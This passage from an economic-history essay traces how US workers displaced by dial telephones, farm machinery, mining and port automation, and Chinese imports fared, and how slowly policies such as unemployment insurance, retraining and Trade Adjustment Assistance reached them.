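In cities without a cutover, operators were about 24 percentage points more likely than these neighbours to be working as operators ten years later. A cutover reduced that gap by about 8 points. The reduction was largest for women over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of the job. These women were about 7 points less likely to have any paid work a decade later. For younger women, the effect on employment was smaller and less certain.

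Compared with similar operators in cities that had not switched, those who still had jobs were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations paid 5–6% less on average. Few found other work in the telephone industry or at private switchboards, and some moved away.

These results probably miss some of the hardship, because a census taken years later does not record months without work. The Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities for a report published in 1933. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had jobs in other industries, and the remaining 27 had neither. Many of those who found work had first been unemployed and then earned less than before.

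### Entrants found other work

Young women who reached working age after a cutover had far fewer openings as operators, but they were about as likely to have a job as young women elsewhere. Among those aged 16 to 25, the share working as operators fell 0.66 percentage points, and the share with any job rose 0.03 points. The estimate for any job has a margin of error of about ±0.8 points, so it does not firmly rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs.

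The evidence on the jobs they took instead makes a large fall less likely. Among young women with jobs, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share who were typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Women in their early twenties often went into office jobs that paid about as well, while teenagers more often took lower-paid work as waitresses. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had never employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. They found no clear fall in wages, though their wage data could not rule out a change of 10%.

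Recovery also depended on the local economy. Young women's employment did fall after a cutover in cities where the Great Depression was most severe, and it recovered less well in manufacturing cities, where most employers hired men.

### No programme for operators

The federal Women's Bureau had recognised the problem by 1933, about fourteen years after AT&T's first cutovers, describing the operators as a "large enough group to be of public interest". But Congress never legislated for it, and no government programme was aimed at the operators. Telephone companies asked local businesses to find work for them.

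General unemployment insurance arrived later in the decade, and how much it helped operators depended on when their city switched to dial. Massachusetts began paying benefits in January 1938, too late for the operators who lost their jobs in Lawrence in 1924, but those who lost theirs in Lowell in 1939 could claim if they met the work-history rules.

### Tractors and cotton pickers

American farms employed 13.6 million people in 1910, the peak of a U.S. Department of Agriculture series that begins in 1820. By 1940 the number had fallen only to 11.0 million, partly because people went back to farming during the Depression. According to Olmstead and Rhode's *Farms and Farm Structure*, about 750,000 more people moved to farms than left them between 1931 and 1933.

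Tractors were the first of the big machines. American farms had about 1,000 of them in 1910, 246,000 in 1920 and 920,000 in 1930. The number grew 14% a year in the 1920s. Early tractors were huge and good mainly for ploughing, but a smaller type introduced in 1924 could also weed between rows of growing crops. The number of tractors passed 4 million in 1953. By 1960, they had replaced most of the horses and mules on commercial farms, freeing about a quarter of the country's cropland from growing feed for the animals.

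Cotton was harder to mechanise because a harvesting machine had to pull the fibre off the plant without ruining it. John Rust perfected a picker with rotating spindles in 1928, but the United States had only 107 picking machines in 1945. Commercial production began in 1948, and the number of machines grew from about 4,000 in 1950 to 38,000 in 1961, or 23% a year. Machines harvested about 96% of the 1969 crop, according to Invention & Technology.

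Cotton-picking machines spread from west to east, largely because of regional differences in cost. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, estimate that harvesting a pound of cotton in 1949 cost western growers 6.9 cents by machine and 13.1 cents by hand, while in the south-eastern states it cost 11.1 cents by machine and 10.7 cents by hand. South-eastern growers kept picking by hand through the 1950s, then mechanised quickly after machine harvesting became cheaper there at the start of the 1960s.

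The table gives yearly rates of decline, calculated from several counts. Figures for all agricultural workers from 1940 come from Infoplease's *Farm and Nonfarm Labor Force, 1940–2005*, whose count is narrower than USDA's and starts at 9.5 million in 1940. Figures for sharecroppers and tenants come from Olmstead and Rhode, and those for Black and white farm operators come from a Census of Agriculture table, *Farm operators in the U.S. by race, 1900 to 1997*.

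| Group | Period | Start | End | Yearly decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All farm workers (USDA) | 1920–40 | 13.4 million | 11.0 million | 1.0% |
| All agricultural workers | 1940–50 | 9.5 million | 7.2 million | 2.8% |
| | 1950–60 | 7.2 million | 5.5 million | 2.7% |
| | 1960–70 | 5.5 million | 3.5 million | 4.4% |
| | 1970–80 | 3.5 million | 3.4 million | 0.3% |
| Southern sharecroppers | 1930–59 | 776,000 | 121,000 | 6.2% |
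| Nonwhite tenant farmers | 1920–40 | 718,000 | 521,000 | 1.6% |
| | 1940–59 | 521,000 | 86,000 | 9.0% |
| Black farm operators | 1950–69 | 560,000 | 87,000 | 9.3% |
| White farm operators | 1950–69 | 4.8 million | 2.6 million | 3.1% |

Farm work shrank slowly enough that retirement and children choosing other careers could have accounted for most of the decline until the 1960s. But the number of nonwhite tenants fell at the same rate as the number of English handloom weavers had between 1831 and 1850. If 4% of the tenants would have left farming each year anyway, machines and other pressures displaced about 240,000 of the 435,000 who left between 1940 and 1959.

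### How landowners stopped needing tenants

A sharecropper's family farmed a plot of someone else's land for a year and received part of the crop as payment. Tenants with their own equipment usually kept a larger share. Landowners used these arrangements partly because cotton needed a lot of labour in spring for preparing the land and planting, in early summer for thinning and weeding, and in autumn for picking. A family with a year's contract was available for all of this work.

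Tractors took over the first of these jobs starting in the 1930s. Landowners still needed people to weed and pick, but only for some weeks of the year, so they could replace families on yearly contracts with workers hired by the day. From the late 1950s, weedkillers replaced much of the hand weeding, and picking machines took over the harvest. Mae Bertha Carter, a former cotton worker quoted by Grove and Heinicke, said of the machines' arrival, "That was the time we was told to leave the farm."

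A few plantation operators kept the families already working their land and waited for them to leave. Many planters in the Mississippi Delta insisted in 1954 that machines had not displaced anyone on their land.

The planters' claim is one side of a long argument about whether machines pushed workers out or better wages elsewhere drew them away. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79% of the decline in hand-picking to higher factory pay and 21% to machines. Donald Holley later attributed 60% to pay and 40% to machines. Grove and Heinicke objected that if factories had been drawing pickers away, growers would have had to pay more to keep them. Instead, picking wages fell by 31% after inflation between 1949 and 1964, about twice as fast as the price of cotton.

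Grove and Heinicke estimated how much each factor changed the supply of pickers and the demand for them in twelve states. They concluded that falling demand was the main cause of the decline in hand picking, and that factory wages mattered much less than earlier studies had found. Wage evidence makes this explanation more convincing than falling supply. The study does not settle why people moved, because it measures how much cotton they picked by hand, not how many migrated. In separate work, Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of Black migration from the South in the 1950s to the mechanical cotton picker alone.

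Federal policy also contributed to the job losses. Congress doubled agricultural research funds in 1946, and some of the money helped develop machine-harvested cotton. The government limited how much cotton each farmer could plant, and for several years it paid growers to plant grass instead. In 1958 these payments took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, equal to 29% of the area planted two years earlier. Petitions for retraining or relocation help for displaced farm workers failed, and federal retraining for displaced workers in general began only in 1962.

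### Where farm workers went

More than 15 million people left farms between 1945 and 1960. The farm population fell from 25% of Americans in 1930 to 5% in 1970, according to Amber Waves (2005). Many Black southerners went to northern cities, where factories, building firms and shops were hiring and pay was higher than in the South. They also left to escape racial segregation and the denial of political rights. They often moved into crowded, segregated districts with poor schools, and American cities became more segregated as they arrived.

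Grove and Heinicke point out that some displaced farm workers stayed where they were or moved to small southern towns. People with more schooling were more likely to migrate, so those who stayed in the region probably had the fewest other options. The jobs that replaced cotton picking were often hundreds of miles away, while a new typing job in Lawrence was close to the old telephone exchange.

### The Social Security Act of 1935

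Congress passed the Social Security Act in August 1935, six years into the Depression. The act created two insurance schemes. One was old-age insurance, a federal pension paid for by a payroll tax on workers and employers. The government began collecting the tax in 1937 and paying monthly pensions in 1940.

Unemployment insurance worked through the states. The Act taxed the payrolls of employers with eight or more workers, but employers in a state with an approved insurance scheme could deduct most of what they paid into it from this tax. In a state without a scheme, employers would have paid the full federal tax and workers would have received no benefits. Wisconsin paid the first benefits in 1936, and every state was paying them by mid-1939.

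Both schemes excluded farm workers and domestic servants. According to DeWitt, in *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers*, these and other exclusions left about half the country's workers outside the Act. Black workers were affected much more because so many of them worked on farms or in private homes. Stoesz (2016), in *The excluded*, stresses the harm to minorities in the southern states.

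### Why the Act left them out

One explanation is that southern politicians wanted to keep Black labour cheap. The political scientists Ira Katznelson and Robert Lieberman hold versions of this view, as do the economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie. Southern Democrats held senior positions in Congress, and President Roosevelt needed their votes. A pension or an unemployment cheque would have given farm workers and servants an income that did not depend on a landowner or employer, so some might have refused the lowest-paid work. Alston and Ferrie argue that the southern elite dropped its resistance to a larger welfare state only after machines had ended its need for cheap field hands.

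DeWitt, a historian at the Social Security Administration, rejects the racial explanation as conceptually flawed and unsupported by the evidence. The alternative explanation is administrative. Factories kept payroll records and could send in contributions for hundreds of people at once, whereas a farmer might hire a few pickers for a week and a household might employ one maid. The Social Security Administration's *Statements Giving Reasons Why Certain Groups Were Excluded From Social Security Act* includes House testimony by Edwin Witte, who directed the committee that prepared the bill, that covering servants would probably require a stamp system, in which employers buy stamps and fix them to a worker's card. The Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, also asked Congress to leave these groups out because contributions would be hard to collect.

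Practice in other countries supports the administrative view. *Left Out*, an article on unemployment insurance, points out that other countries' schemes had also excluded farm workers and servants, and that the experts who drafted the American law were in close contact with their counterparts abroad. Southern racism cannot explain the exclusions abroad, but it could still explain why Congress accepted the experts' advice so readily.

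The dates of the later extensions fit neither argument well. In 1950, when Congress first gave some farm workers pensions, the country had only about 4,000 mechanical cotton pickers, and south-eastern growers still picked nearly everything by hand. The extension therefore came earlier than Alston and Ferrie's argument would suggest, although it covered only workers with steady jobs and left out most harvest hands. From 1951, however, many farm employers were sending in payroll taxes for pensions, which weakens the argument that the government could not collect contributions from farms. Congress still waited another 25 years to extend unemployment insurance to farm workers. Seasonal work may account for some of that delay, because harvest hands could have claimed benefits every winter and farmers did not want to pay for them.

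Administrative difficulty is a good explanation for the experts' original choice. It is a much less convincing explanation for how long farm workers were excluded from unemployment insurance, which probably had more to do with the interests of farm employers.

### Forty-one years to unemployment insurance

Congress extended coverage in three main steps. The table shows the lag from 1920, when farm employment began its long decline, and from the 1935 Act. The last column gives the number of people working in agriculture in the nearest year with data.

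| Extension | Passed | In force | Years from 1920 to coverage | Years from the 1935 Act to the new law | Agricultural workers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions for farm and domestic workers with regular jobs | 1950 | 1951 | 31 | 15 | 7.2 million |
| Pensions for most other farm workers, and for farmers | 1954 | 1955 | 35 | 19 | 6.5 million |
| Unemployment insurance for workers on larger farms and for some domestic workers | 1976 | 1978 | 58 | 41 | 3.4 million |

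Almost all of the delay after 1935 was enactment lag. Congress had discussed these workers and chosen to exclude them, so it did not need time to notice them. After the 1976 law passed, coverage began in little more than a year. (A temporary federal programme had paid some uncovered workers from 1975.)

Millions more agricultural jobs disappeared after farm workers gained pension coverage. About half of the fall in agricultural employment between 1940 and 1975 had happened by 1955. Farm workers gained unemployment insurance, which is more useful to a displaced worker of 35, when nearly two-thirds of the 1940 jobs had gone and the decline had almost stopped.

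The 1976 law required unemployment insurance coverage only on farms that employed at least ten workers in twenty weeks of the year or paid $20,000 in wages in a quarter. Most people who worked on farms were not employees. Family members made up three-quarters of the farm workforce in 1910 and still about 70% in the 1990s. A tenant whose landlord ended the lease had not lost a wage-paying job, so unemployment insurance might have done little for many of the people whom tractors displaced, even if Congress had included farms in 1935. Soon after the law extended coverage to farms, unemployment insurance began to reach a smaller share of the unemployed.

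Telephone operators lost their jobs far more suddenly than farm workers did and had no programme to help them, yet young women entering work in the same cities soon found other jobs. The operators who suffered lasting harm were mostly older, and they were few enough for local employers to absorb many of them. Congress had decades to act for farm workers. But the tenants and sharecroppers among them lost their work quickly and in numbers too large for the rural South to absorb, and most of their families had left the land by the time unemployment insurance reached farms.

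## The American automation debate of the 1950s and 1960s

In 1961 and 1962, Congress passed its first laws to retrain people who had lost their jobs to machines, after a decade in which each economic recovery left unemployment higher than the last. At the time, it still excluded farm workers from unemployment insurance. *MDTA*, Kremen's Labor Department history of the 1962 law, puts unemployment at 3.9% in 1947 and 5.7% in 1960. The share of the unemployed who had been out of work for at least 27 weeks rose from 7% to 11%. Many Americans blamed automation, meaning new machines and computers that ran with little human control.

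### Coal, docks and factories

Coal miners lost their jobs fastest. Machines had cut under the coal seam since about 1900, but most miners still loaded the coal by hand until loading machines took over in the 1940s. In West Virginia, these machines handled 2% of the coal in 1935 and 99% in 1955, according to the State of West Virginia's *From Shovels to Machines*. Companies also brought in continuous miners, machines that cut and loaded coal in one step. In 1950, according to e-WV's *Coal Mine Mechanization*, the United Mine Workers union accepted more machines in exchange for better pay and conditions for the miners who remained.

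Soft-coal mines employed about 416,000 men in 1950, 227,000 in 1954 and 169,000 in 1960, according to US Bureau of Mines counts in the National Mining Association's *Growth of the Bituminous Coal Mining Industry in the United States* (2016). Employment fell 8.6% a year over the decade, close to the rate for English handloom weavers between 1831 and 1850, but it fell 14% a year in the first four years. If attrition was 4% a year, as in the earlier invented example, mine owners laid off about 134,000 men in those four years.

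Demand for coal was also falling, and the mines dug a fifth less in 1960 than in 1950. But output per man-day rose from 6.8 to 12.8 tons, partly because open-pit mining spread. At the 1960 rate, the mines could have dug the 1950 tonnage with about 210,000 men, half the number they had employed. Many mining districts had little other industry. Myers, in a thesis on McDowell County, West Virginia, describes how the county's economy and population shrank between 1950 and 1970 as miners left for the Midwest.

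Longshoremen, who load and unload ships, faced the same threat later. They handled most cargo piece by piece until 1956, when shipping lines began using containers, large metal boxes that cranes lift whole. Pacific ports handled 494,000 tons of container cargo in 1960 and 8.7 million in 1970, according to Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023), which cites a book by Lincoln Fairley, the Pacific longshoremen's research director until 1967. Productivity on those docks more than doubled in the decade, but the registered workforce shrank slowly because trade was growing.

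| Group | Period | Start | End | Yearly decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-coal miners | 1950–54 | 416,000 | 227,000 | 14.0% |
| | 1954–57 | 227,000 | 229,000 | none |
| | 1957–61 | 229,000 | 150,000 | 9.9% |
| | 1961–69 | 150,000 | 125,000 | 2.3% |
| Pacific longshoremen | 1960–70 | 16,002 | 14,381 | 1.1% |
| Atlantic and Gulf longshoremen | 1960–70 | 27,998 | 18,197 | 4.2% |

Factories attracted most of the public worry, but their total employment fell slowly. In early 1966 they had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War in 1953. Manufacturing employed more than 17 million people, so the loss was well under 1% a year. Some industries lost jobs faster. The union leader George Meany pointed out that steel output had fallen 3% from its 1959 level while steel employment had fallen 12%.

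Because most factory jobs disappeared through attrition, the loss fell largely on people entering the workforce. Walter Buckingham, a professor of industrial management, told Congress that the displaced worker was not fired but "the one who is not hired".

### Two laws in two years

Congress held hearings on automation in 1955 and 1960. Most of the industrialists and officials who testified rejected the idea that machines would do lasting harm, though some conceded that workers might suffer in the short run.

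The Area Redevelopment Act of May 1961 targeted places with high and lasting unemployment, including the coalfields. It offered loans to companies opening or expanding there, money for public facilities, and a small amount of retraining. Senator Paul Douglas had proposed such a law in 1955, but President Eisenhower vetoed two versions before President Kennedy signed one, an enactment lag of about six years. By then 64% of the soft-coal jobs of 1950 had disappeared.

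The Manpower Development and Training Act took much less time. Kennedy sent the bill to Congress at the end of May 1961 and it became law on 15 March 1962. It paid for courses in new occupations and gave trainees a weekly allowance, roughly equal to unemployment benefit, for up to a year. At first the full allowance went mainly to heads of households with at least three years' work experience. The act, *Public Law 87-415* (1962), also provided for information programmes on how to prevent or ease the harm automation did to workers. Later that year Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs to imports.

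The two laws came early for longshoremen, because containers had only just arrived, and for most factory workers, because automation had not yet put many of them out of work. For coal miners, the laws came more than a decade after the heaviest layoffs began.

### The Triple Revolution memorandum

In March 1964 a group of activists, academics and trade unionists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that these measures were far too small. The signatories of their memorandum (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964) included the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the chemist Linus Pauling and the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin. The three revolutions it described were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

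The committee argued that cybernation would break the link between jobs and incomes. Machines could produce almost unlimited goods with little human labour, but people without wages could not buy them, so unemployment would grow while factories stood unused. As evidence, it cited productivity growth above 3.5% a year in 1961–63 and an official unemployment rate that stayed at or above 5.5%. It estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, because the statistics left out those who had given up looking. It also claimed that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957–62 through its own efforts.

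"The Triple Revolution" mainly proposed a guaranteed income for every individual and family "as a matter of right", to replace unemployment insurance and poor relief. For the transition, it called for public works, up to a million low-cost homes a year, higher taxes on the rich, and government licensing to regulate how fast cybernation spread. The signatories warned that without such measures the country would face "unprecedented economic and social disorder". Two of them, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, thought the transitional programme was out of date because machines would take the new jobs too.

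A White House lawyer replied two weeks later that the administration was already fighting poverty and had asked Congress for a commission on technological change. Johnson signed the law creating the commission in August 1964.

### What the national commission found

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress had 14 members, including Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the economist Robert Solow. Its central finding, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), was that "a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress has not occurred". The commission did not expect one in the next ten years either.

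The commission based this mainly on output per hour, reasoning that any technical revolution large enough to transform the economy would show up there. Output per hour in the private economy had grown 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Outside farming, growth had risen only from 2% to 2.5% a year. The commission also drew on a study of 20 major innovations, which found that the average time from discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 after 1945. It concluded that any technology likely to matter economically by 1975 was probably already recognisable.

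The commission blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand. Unemployment falls only if output grows faster than the combined growth of productivity and the labour force, minus any fall in working hours. The commission expected productivity to grow 2.8% a year, the labour force to grow 1.9%, and hours to fall by perhaps 0.3%. Output would therefore have to grow more than 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown only 2.4% a year.

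The members did not think that growth would be enough for everybody. They recommended:

- 500,000 public service jobs to begin with, at a cost of about $2 billion, for people who could not find other work;
- a minimum income for families, possibly through a negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings fall below a set level;
- higher and longer unemployment benefits under federal standards, since the average benefit replaced only about 35% of earlier earnings;
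- a single federal employment service with computerised job matching, in place of the services run by the states.

Congress never enacted the job guarantee, the general income floor, the federal benefit standards or the federal employment service, though it did fund temporary public jobs in the 1970s. Five commission members, including Reuther, complained in the report that it lacked a tone of urgency. By the time it appeared, many politicians also felt little urgency. Unemployment was about 5.0% when Johnson created the commission and 3.8% when it reported, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2014).

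### How Pacific longshoremen sold their work rules

Longshoremen on the Pacific coast had negotiated their own protection before Congress acted. Their union, led by Harry Bridges, had used strikes since the 1930s to win control over how its members worked. Sling loads could not exceed 2,100 pounds, and in an eight-man crew four men often rested while the other four worked. Carlsson explains in *Mechanization on the Waterfront* that Bridges came to believe the union could delay machines but would eventually lose a fight over them.

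In the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the longshoremen's union gave employers the right to change working methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring unnecessary men. In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund guaranteed longshoremen a minimum number of paid hours a week, later set at 35, if the changes reduced their work. It also paid for early retirement, with a bonus of $7,920 for men over 62. Carlsson estimates that the deal saved the industry about $200 million by 1966, nearly seven times what it paid.

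The agreement was possible because the union had work rules that the employers needed to buy out and could stop work in every port on the coast. The employers also bargained through one association that could share the cost among them. Unions in general were much stronger than they are now. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) puts membership at about a third of American workers in the 1950s and about a tenth today. Southern sharecroppers, by contrast, had no work rules that a landowner needed to buy out.

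The guarantee covered only men who were fully registered in 1960, not partly registered "class B" men, casual workers or future recruits. It did not apply when work fell because trade had declined, and payments would shrink if the fund ran short. More than a third of the union's voters opposed the deal, and younger men were especially critical. The longshoreman and writer Eric Hoffer argued that his generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited.

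The hours guarantee was never seriously tested because trade boomed, partly due to the Vietnam War. In 1966 the fund still held $13 million, which the union paid out as $1,200 bonuses to full-time men. The next contract dropped the guarantee and raised the retirement bonus to $13,000. Once containers reduced the work, longshoremen struck for 134 days in 1971–72, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974). They won a new guarantee of 36 hours a week for fully registered men and 18 for class B men, though employers capped its cost at $5.2 million a year.

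Fairley wrote in 1979 that no registered longshoreman had been laid off. He had helped negotiate the 1960 agreement, so he was not neutral, but a decline of 1.1% a year is slow enough for attrition to cover. Cargo still moved from San Francisco across the bay to Oakland, which had more space and better rail links, and by the mid-1970s San Francisco's waterfront was largely empty.

### Retraining turns to the poor

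The commission reported in 1966 that training under the 1962 Act had paid for itself in economic terms. Later research was more cautious. In a 1978 article, the economist Orley Ashenfelter compared the earnings of people who took the Act's classroom courses in 1964 with those of other workers. Immediately after training, men earned about $150 to $500 more a year, but perhaps half of that gain had disappeared within five years. Women's gains of $300 to $600 a year lasted.

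These estimates are uncertain because the courses did not enroll people at random. Trainees' earnings had also dropped in the year before they enrolled, and some would have recovered without training. The gains were worth having but too small to replace a miner's lost wage.

By the mid-1960s the programme was serving different people. Experienced workers were finding jobs as the economy grew, so teenagers, people with little schooling and Black workers made up a larger share of the unemployed. According to CLASP's *Workforce Timeline*, Congress amended the Act, originally meant for workers who had lost their jobs to automation, to include school dropouts and other groups. In 1966 the Labor Department decided to reserve about two-thirds of the effort for disadvantaged people. *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training* (Mullin, 2022) traces similar changes of emphasis through the following decades.

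This was a reasonable use of the money in a boom, but it means the results are weak evidence of how well retraining would have worked for large numbers of experienced workers who lost their jobs at once.

### Was the alarm mistaken?

The historian McGee calls the mood of the mid-1960s an "automation panic" in *Confronting Automation*. A reviewer of the commission's report in The New York Review of Books thought the government had appointed the commission to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment".

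The alarm was wrong about the economy as a whole. Unemployment fell while machines kept improving, and it fell most among the people whom cybernation was supposed to make unemployable. In 1965 the rate for workers with no more than eight years of schooling fell from 7.6% to 5.9%, while the rate for college graduates barely changed. Stronger demand would not have helped less educated workers so much if employers had stopped needing them. The Triple Revolution committee had predicted that Black unemployment would not fall substantially, but the commission found that Black workers gained more than proportionately from job growth.

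Economic growth did much of what the new programmes had been designed to do. Congress cut taxes in 1964 and military spending on Vietnam raised demand further, so displaced workers looked for new jobs in one of the best labour markets of the century. The pace of automation was manageable, and strong demand made it easier to manage. It is unclear whether the 1962 Act would have coped with faster job losses or a weak economy.

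National growth did not solve the problem in coal mining, where output per man-day rose 6.6% a year in the 1950s, about twice the average for the private economy. The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in his introduction that "Appalachia is evidence of our failure to cope with it". The mines never rehired most of the men they had laid off, and those who found work usually had to leave home for it.

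The commission's job projections for 1975 assumed 3% unemployment, because its members did not believe that voters or officials would allow slow growth to return. After the oil shock of 1973 and a deep recession, the actual rate in 1975 was 8.5%.

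## Import competition from China and Trade Adjustment Assistance

When Chinese goods began to displace American factory workers in large numbers around 2000, the United States already had a programme for people who lost their jobs to imports. Congress had created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962, the same year as the retraining act. Workers therefore did not have to wait for a new law, but TAA reached only a minority of those it was meant for, and many of them waited months or years.

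### A surge that economists expected to be harmless

Despite its huge workforce, China traded little with other countries until its government opened the economy much further in 1992. Some 250 million people then moved from farms to cities, and output per worker in Chinese factories grew 8% a year between 1998 and 2007. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015 (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021, *On the Persistence of the China Shock*). Growth was fastest after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and China's share of the American market levelled off around 2010. Economists call this surge of Chinese imports into rich countries the China shock.

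According to *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016), most trade economists around 2000 thought imports did little lasting damage to workers in rich countries. They expected that if a furniture factory in North Carolina closed, its workers would soon find jobs in other industries or towns. Any loss would be slightly lower pay for less educated workers nationwide, so furniture towns would need no special help.

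Autor, Dorn and Hanson published their main evidence against this view in 2013, three years after the surge had levelled off. Congress had already widened TAA in 2009.

### Comparing places by what they made

The studies divide the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. They measure each zone's exposure to Chinese imports by what its employers produced:

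exposure of zone i = sum over industries j of sᵢⱼ × (ΔMⱼ / Aⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the share of the zone's workers employed in industry j at the start, ΔMⱼ is the rise in American imports from China in that industry, and Aⱼ is the size of the industry's American market (domestic output plus imports minus exports). Suppose 20% of a zone's workers make furniture, and imports of Chinese furniture rise by an amount equal to 15% of the American furniture market. Furniture then adds 3 percentage points to the zone's exposure. Tennessee and Alabama both had many factories, but Tennessee was much more exposed because it made furniture while Alabama had more heavy industry.

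Imports can also rise because of changes within the United States, which would distort the comparison. A housing boom, for example, raises both furniture imports and jobs in American furniture factories, which hides some of the damage from imports. The researchers therefore used an instrument, as in the study of threshing machines and soil. It was the growth of China's exports in each industry to eight other rich countries (Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland). If Chinese furniture also sold much better in all of these countries, the cause was probably in China.

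This method would fail if demand for the same goods changed in the same way in all the rich countries at once, but a different method, which removes changes in the buying country's demand, gave similar results. Computers replacing workers also do not seem to explain the results, because the researchers found almost no correlation between a zone's exposure to Chinese imports and its exposure to that kind of technology.

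### How fast the factories shed jobs

American manufacturing lost jobs slowly in the 1990s and quickly after 1999. The table uses industry averages from the 2016 review by Autor and colleagues, converted to the yearly rate of decline used in earlier sections.

| Period | Yearly rise in Chinese imports, as a share of the American market | Yearly fall in employment in the average manufacturing industry |
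|---|---|---|
| 1991–99 | 0.27 points | 0.3% |
| 1999–2007 | 0.84 points | 3.6% |
| 2007–11 | 0.30 points | 5.6% |

The last row includes the recession of 2007–09, when factories lost many jobs for reasons unrelated to China. Total factory employment fell a little more slowly than the industry average, from about 17.3 million in 2000 to 13.9 million in 2007, or 3.1% a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll counts.

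Some places lost jobs faster. In North Hickory, a furniture-making area of North Carolina, 43% of working-age people had a factory job in 2000, and the area's exposure to Chinese imports rose by 4.4 percentage points by 2012. In the 2021 paper, Autor and colleagues estimate that each point of exposure lowered the share of people with factory jobs by 1.45 points between 2001 and 2007. By that estimate, North Hickory's share would have fallen from 43.0% to 36.6% in six years, or 2.6% a year, from Chinese imports alone.

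North Hickory's factories were also losing jobs for the same reasons as factories elsewhere. Causes other than China explain about 45% to 75% of the national decline, depending on the estimate. They add roughly 1.4% to 2.3% a year to North Hickory's losses, for a total of 4% to 5% a year. This figure is calculated from average relationships, not a count of jobs, so the true rate could have been higher.

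Even so, the rate is much lower than the 14% a year at which coal mines lost jobs in the early 1950s, and close to the 4% attrition assumed in earlier examples. Attrition could therefore have covered most of the job losses, and to a large extent it did. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) attributes 56% of the long-term decline in factory jobs to fewer young people starting work in factories. But many jobs also disappeared when plants closed and laid off everyone at once.

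More than 90% of the job losses were in the third of manufacturing most exposed to China, including textiles, clothing, leather, furniture, electronics and toys, according to *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025). Men had held 68% of factory jobs, but women lost about as many factory jobs as men did, partly because textile mills employed so many women. Black workers without degrees lost nearly as many jobs as white workers without degrees, although there were several times more white factory workers.

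### The places recovered, but the workers did not

Autor and colleagues compared a zone more exposed than three-quarters of the country with one more exposed than only a quarter. Between 2001 and 2019, the share of working-age people with a factory job fell 1.18 percentage points further in the more exposed zone. Other employers did not make up for the lost jobs, so the share with any job also fell further there, by almost as much. Income per person grew 1.76 points less.

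These gaps were still there in 2019, nine years after the surge levelled off. Few people left, and only immigrants and American-born adults aged 25 to 39 moved out of exposed zones in clearly greater numbers.

The damage was greatest in zones with few college graduates. In these zones, each point of exposure lowered factory employment by 1.74 points and total employment by 2.47, so shops and other local employers cut jobs too. Zones with more graduates eventually recovered, partly because people moved away. Raleigh-Cary, also in North Carolina, was almost as exposed as North Hickory, but only 17% of its working-age people had factory jobs in 2000. Of its working-age people, 34% had a degree, compared with 16% in North Hickory.

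These figures compare places, whose populations change. For *Places versus people*, Autor and colleagues used employers' unemployment insurance records to follow individual workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. They reported results for a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average. More than a third of factory workers faced a shock at least that large.

Such a zone lost about one in seven of its factory jobs. Other employers added jobs slowly until 2010 and then much faster, so by 2019 the zone had more jobs than it would have had without the extra exposure. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and many of the rest were in shops and restaurants. The share of people with a job was still about one percentage point lower, because the population had grown faster than employment.

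The 2021 paper found that the working-age population of exposed zones was flat or falling, while the 2025 paper found that it grew 3–5% more than elsewhere, mostly after 2010. The papers handle earlier population trends differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both found a lasting fall in the share of people with jobs.

The new jobs went mainly to people who had not worked in the factories. Many were women, graduates, immigrants, or American-born Hispanic people who were still children in 2000. About two-thirds of the net job growth was in the lowest-paid third of the earnings distribution. Most existing factory workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their pay grew more slowly than that of similar workers elsewhere. Some stopped working, and only a few found work in other industries.

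Employment fell sharply among incumbents who had started in the lowest-paid third, while those in the highest-paid third had almost caught up by 2019. Incumbents in exposed zones became less likely to take a job in another part of the country. In the 2025 essay, Autor and colleagues suggest several reasons, including family ties, the cost of moving, and trouble in towns with similar industries.

As with the telephone operators, workers who already held the jobs suffered while people entering the workforce found other work, but the factories in towns like North Hickory had supported much more of the local economy than the telephone exchanges had.

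Coal districts after 1980 are a closer comparison. American coal employment fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000, or 5.5% a year. Autor and colleagues found lower employment rates in coal-dependent zones 26 years after the decline began, whereas areas hit hard by the recession of 2007–09 recovered much more of their lost employment. Lasting damage therefore seems common when a place loses its main industry, and the China shock stands out because it affected so many places.

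### How many jobs the country lost

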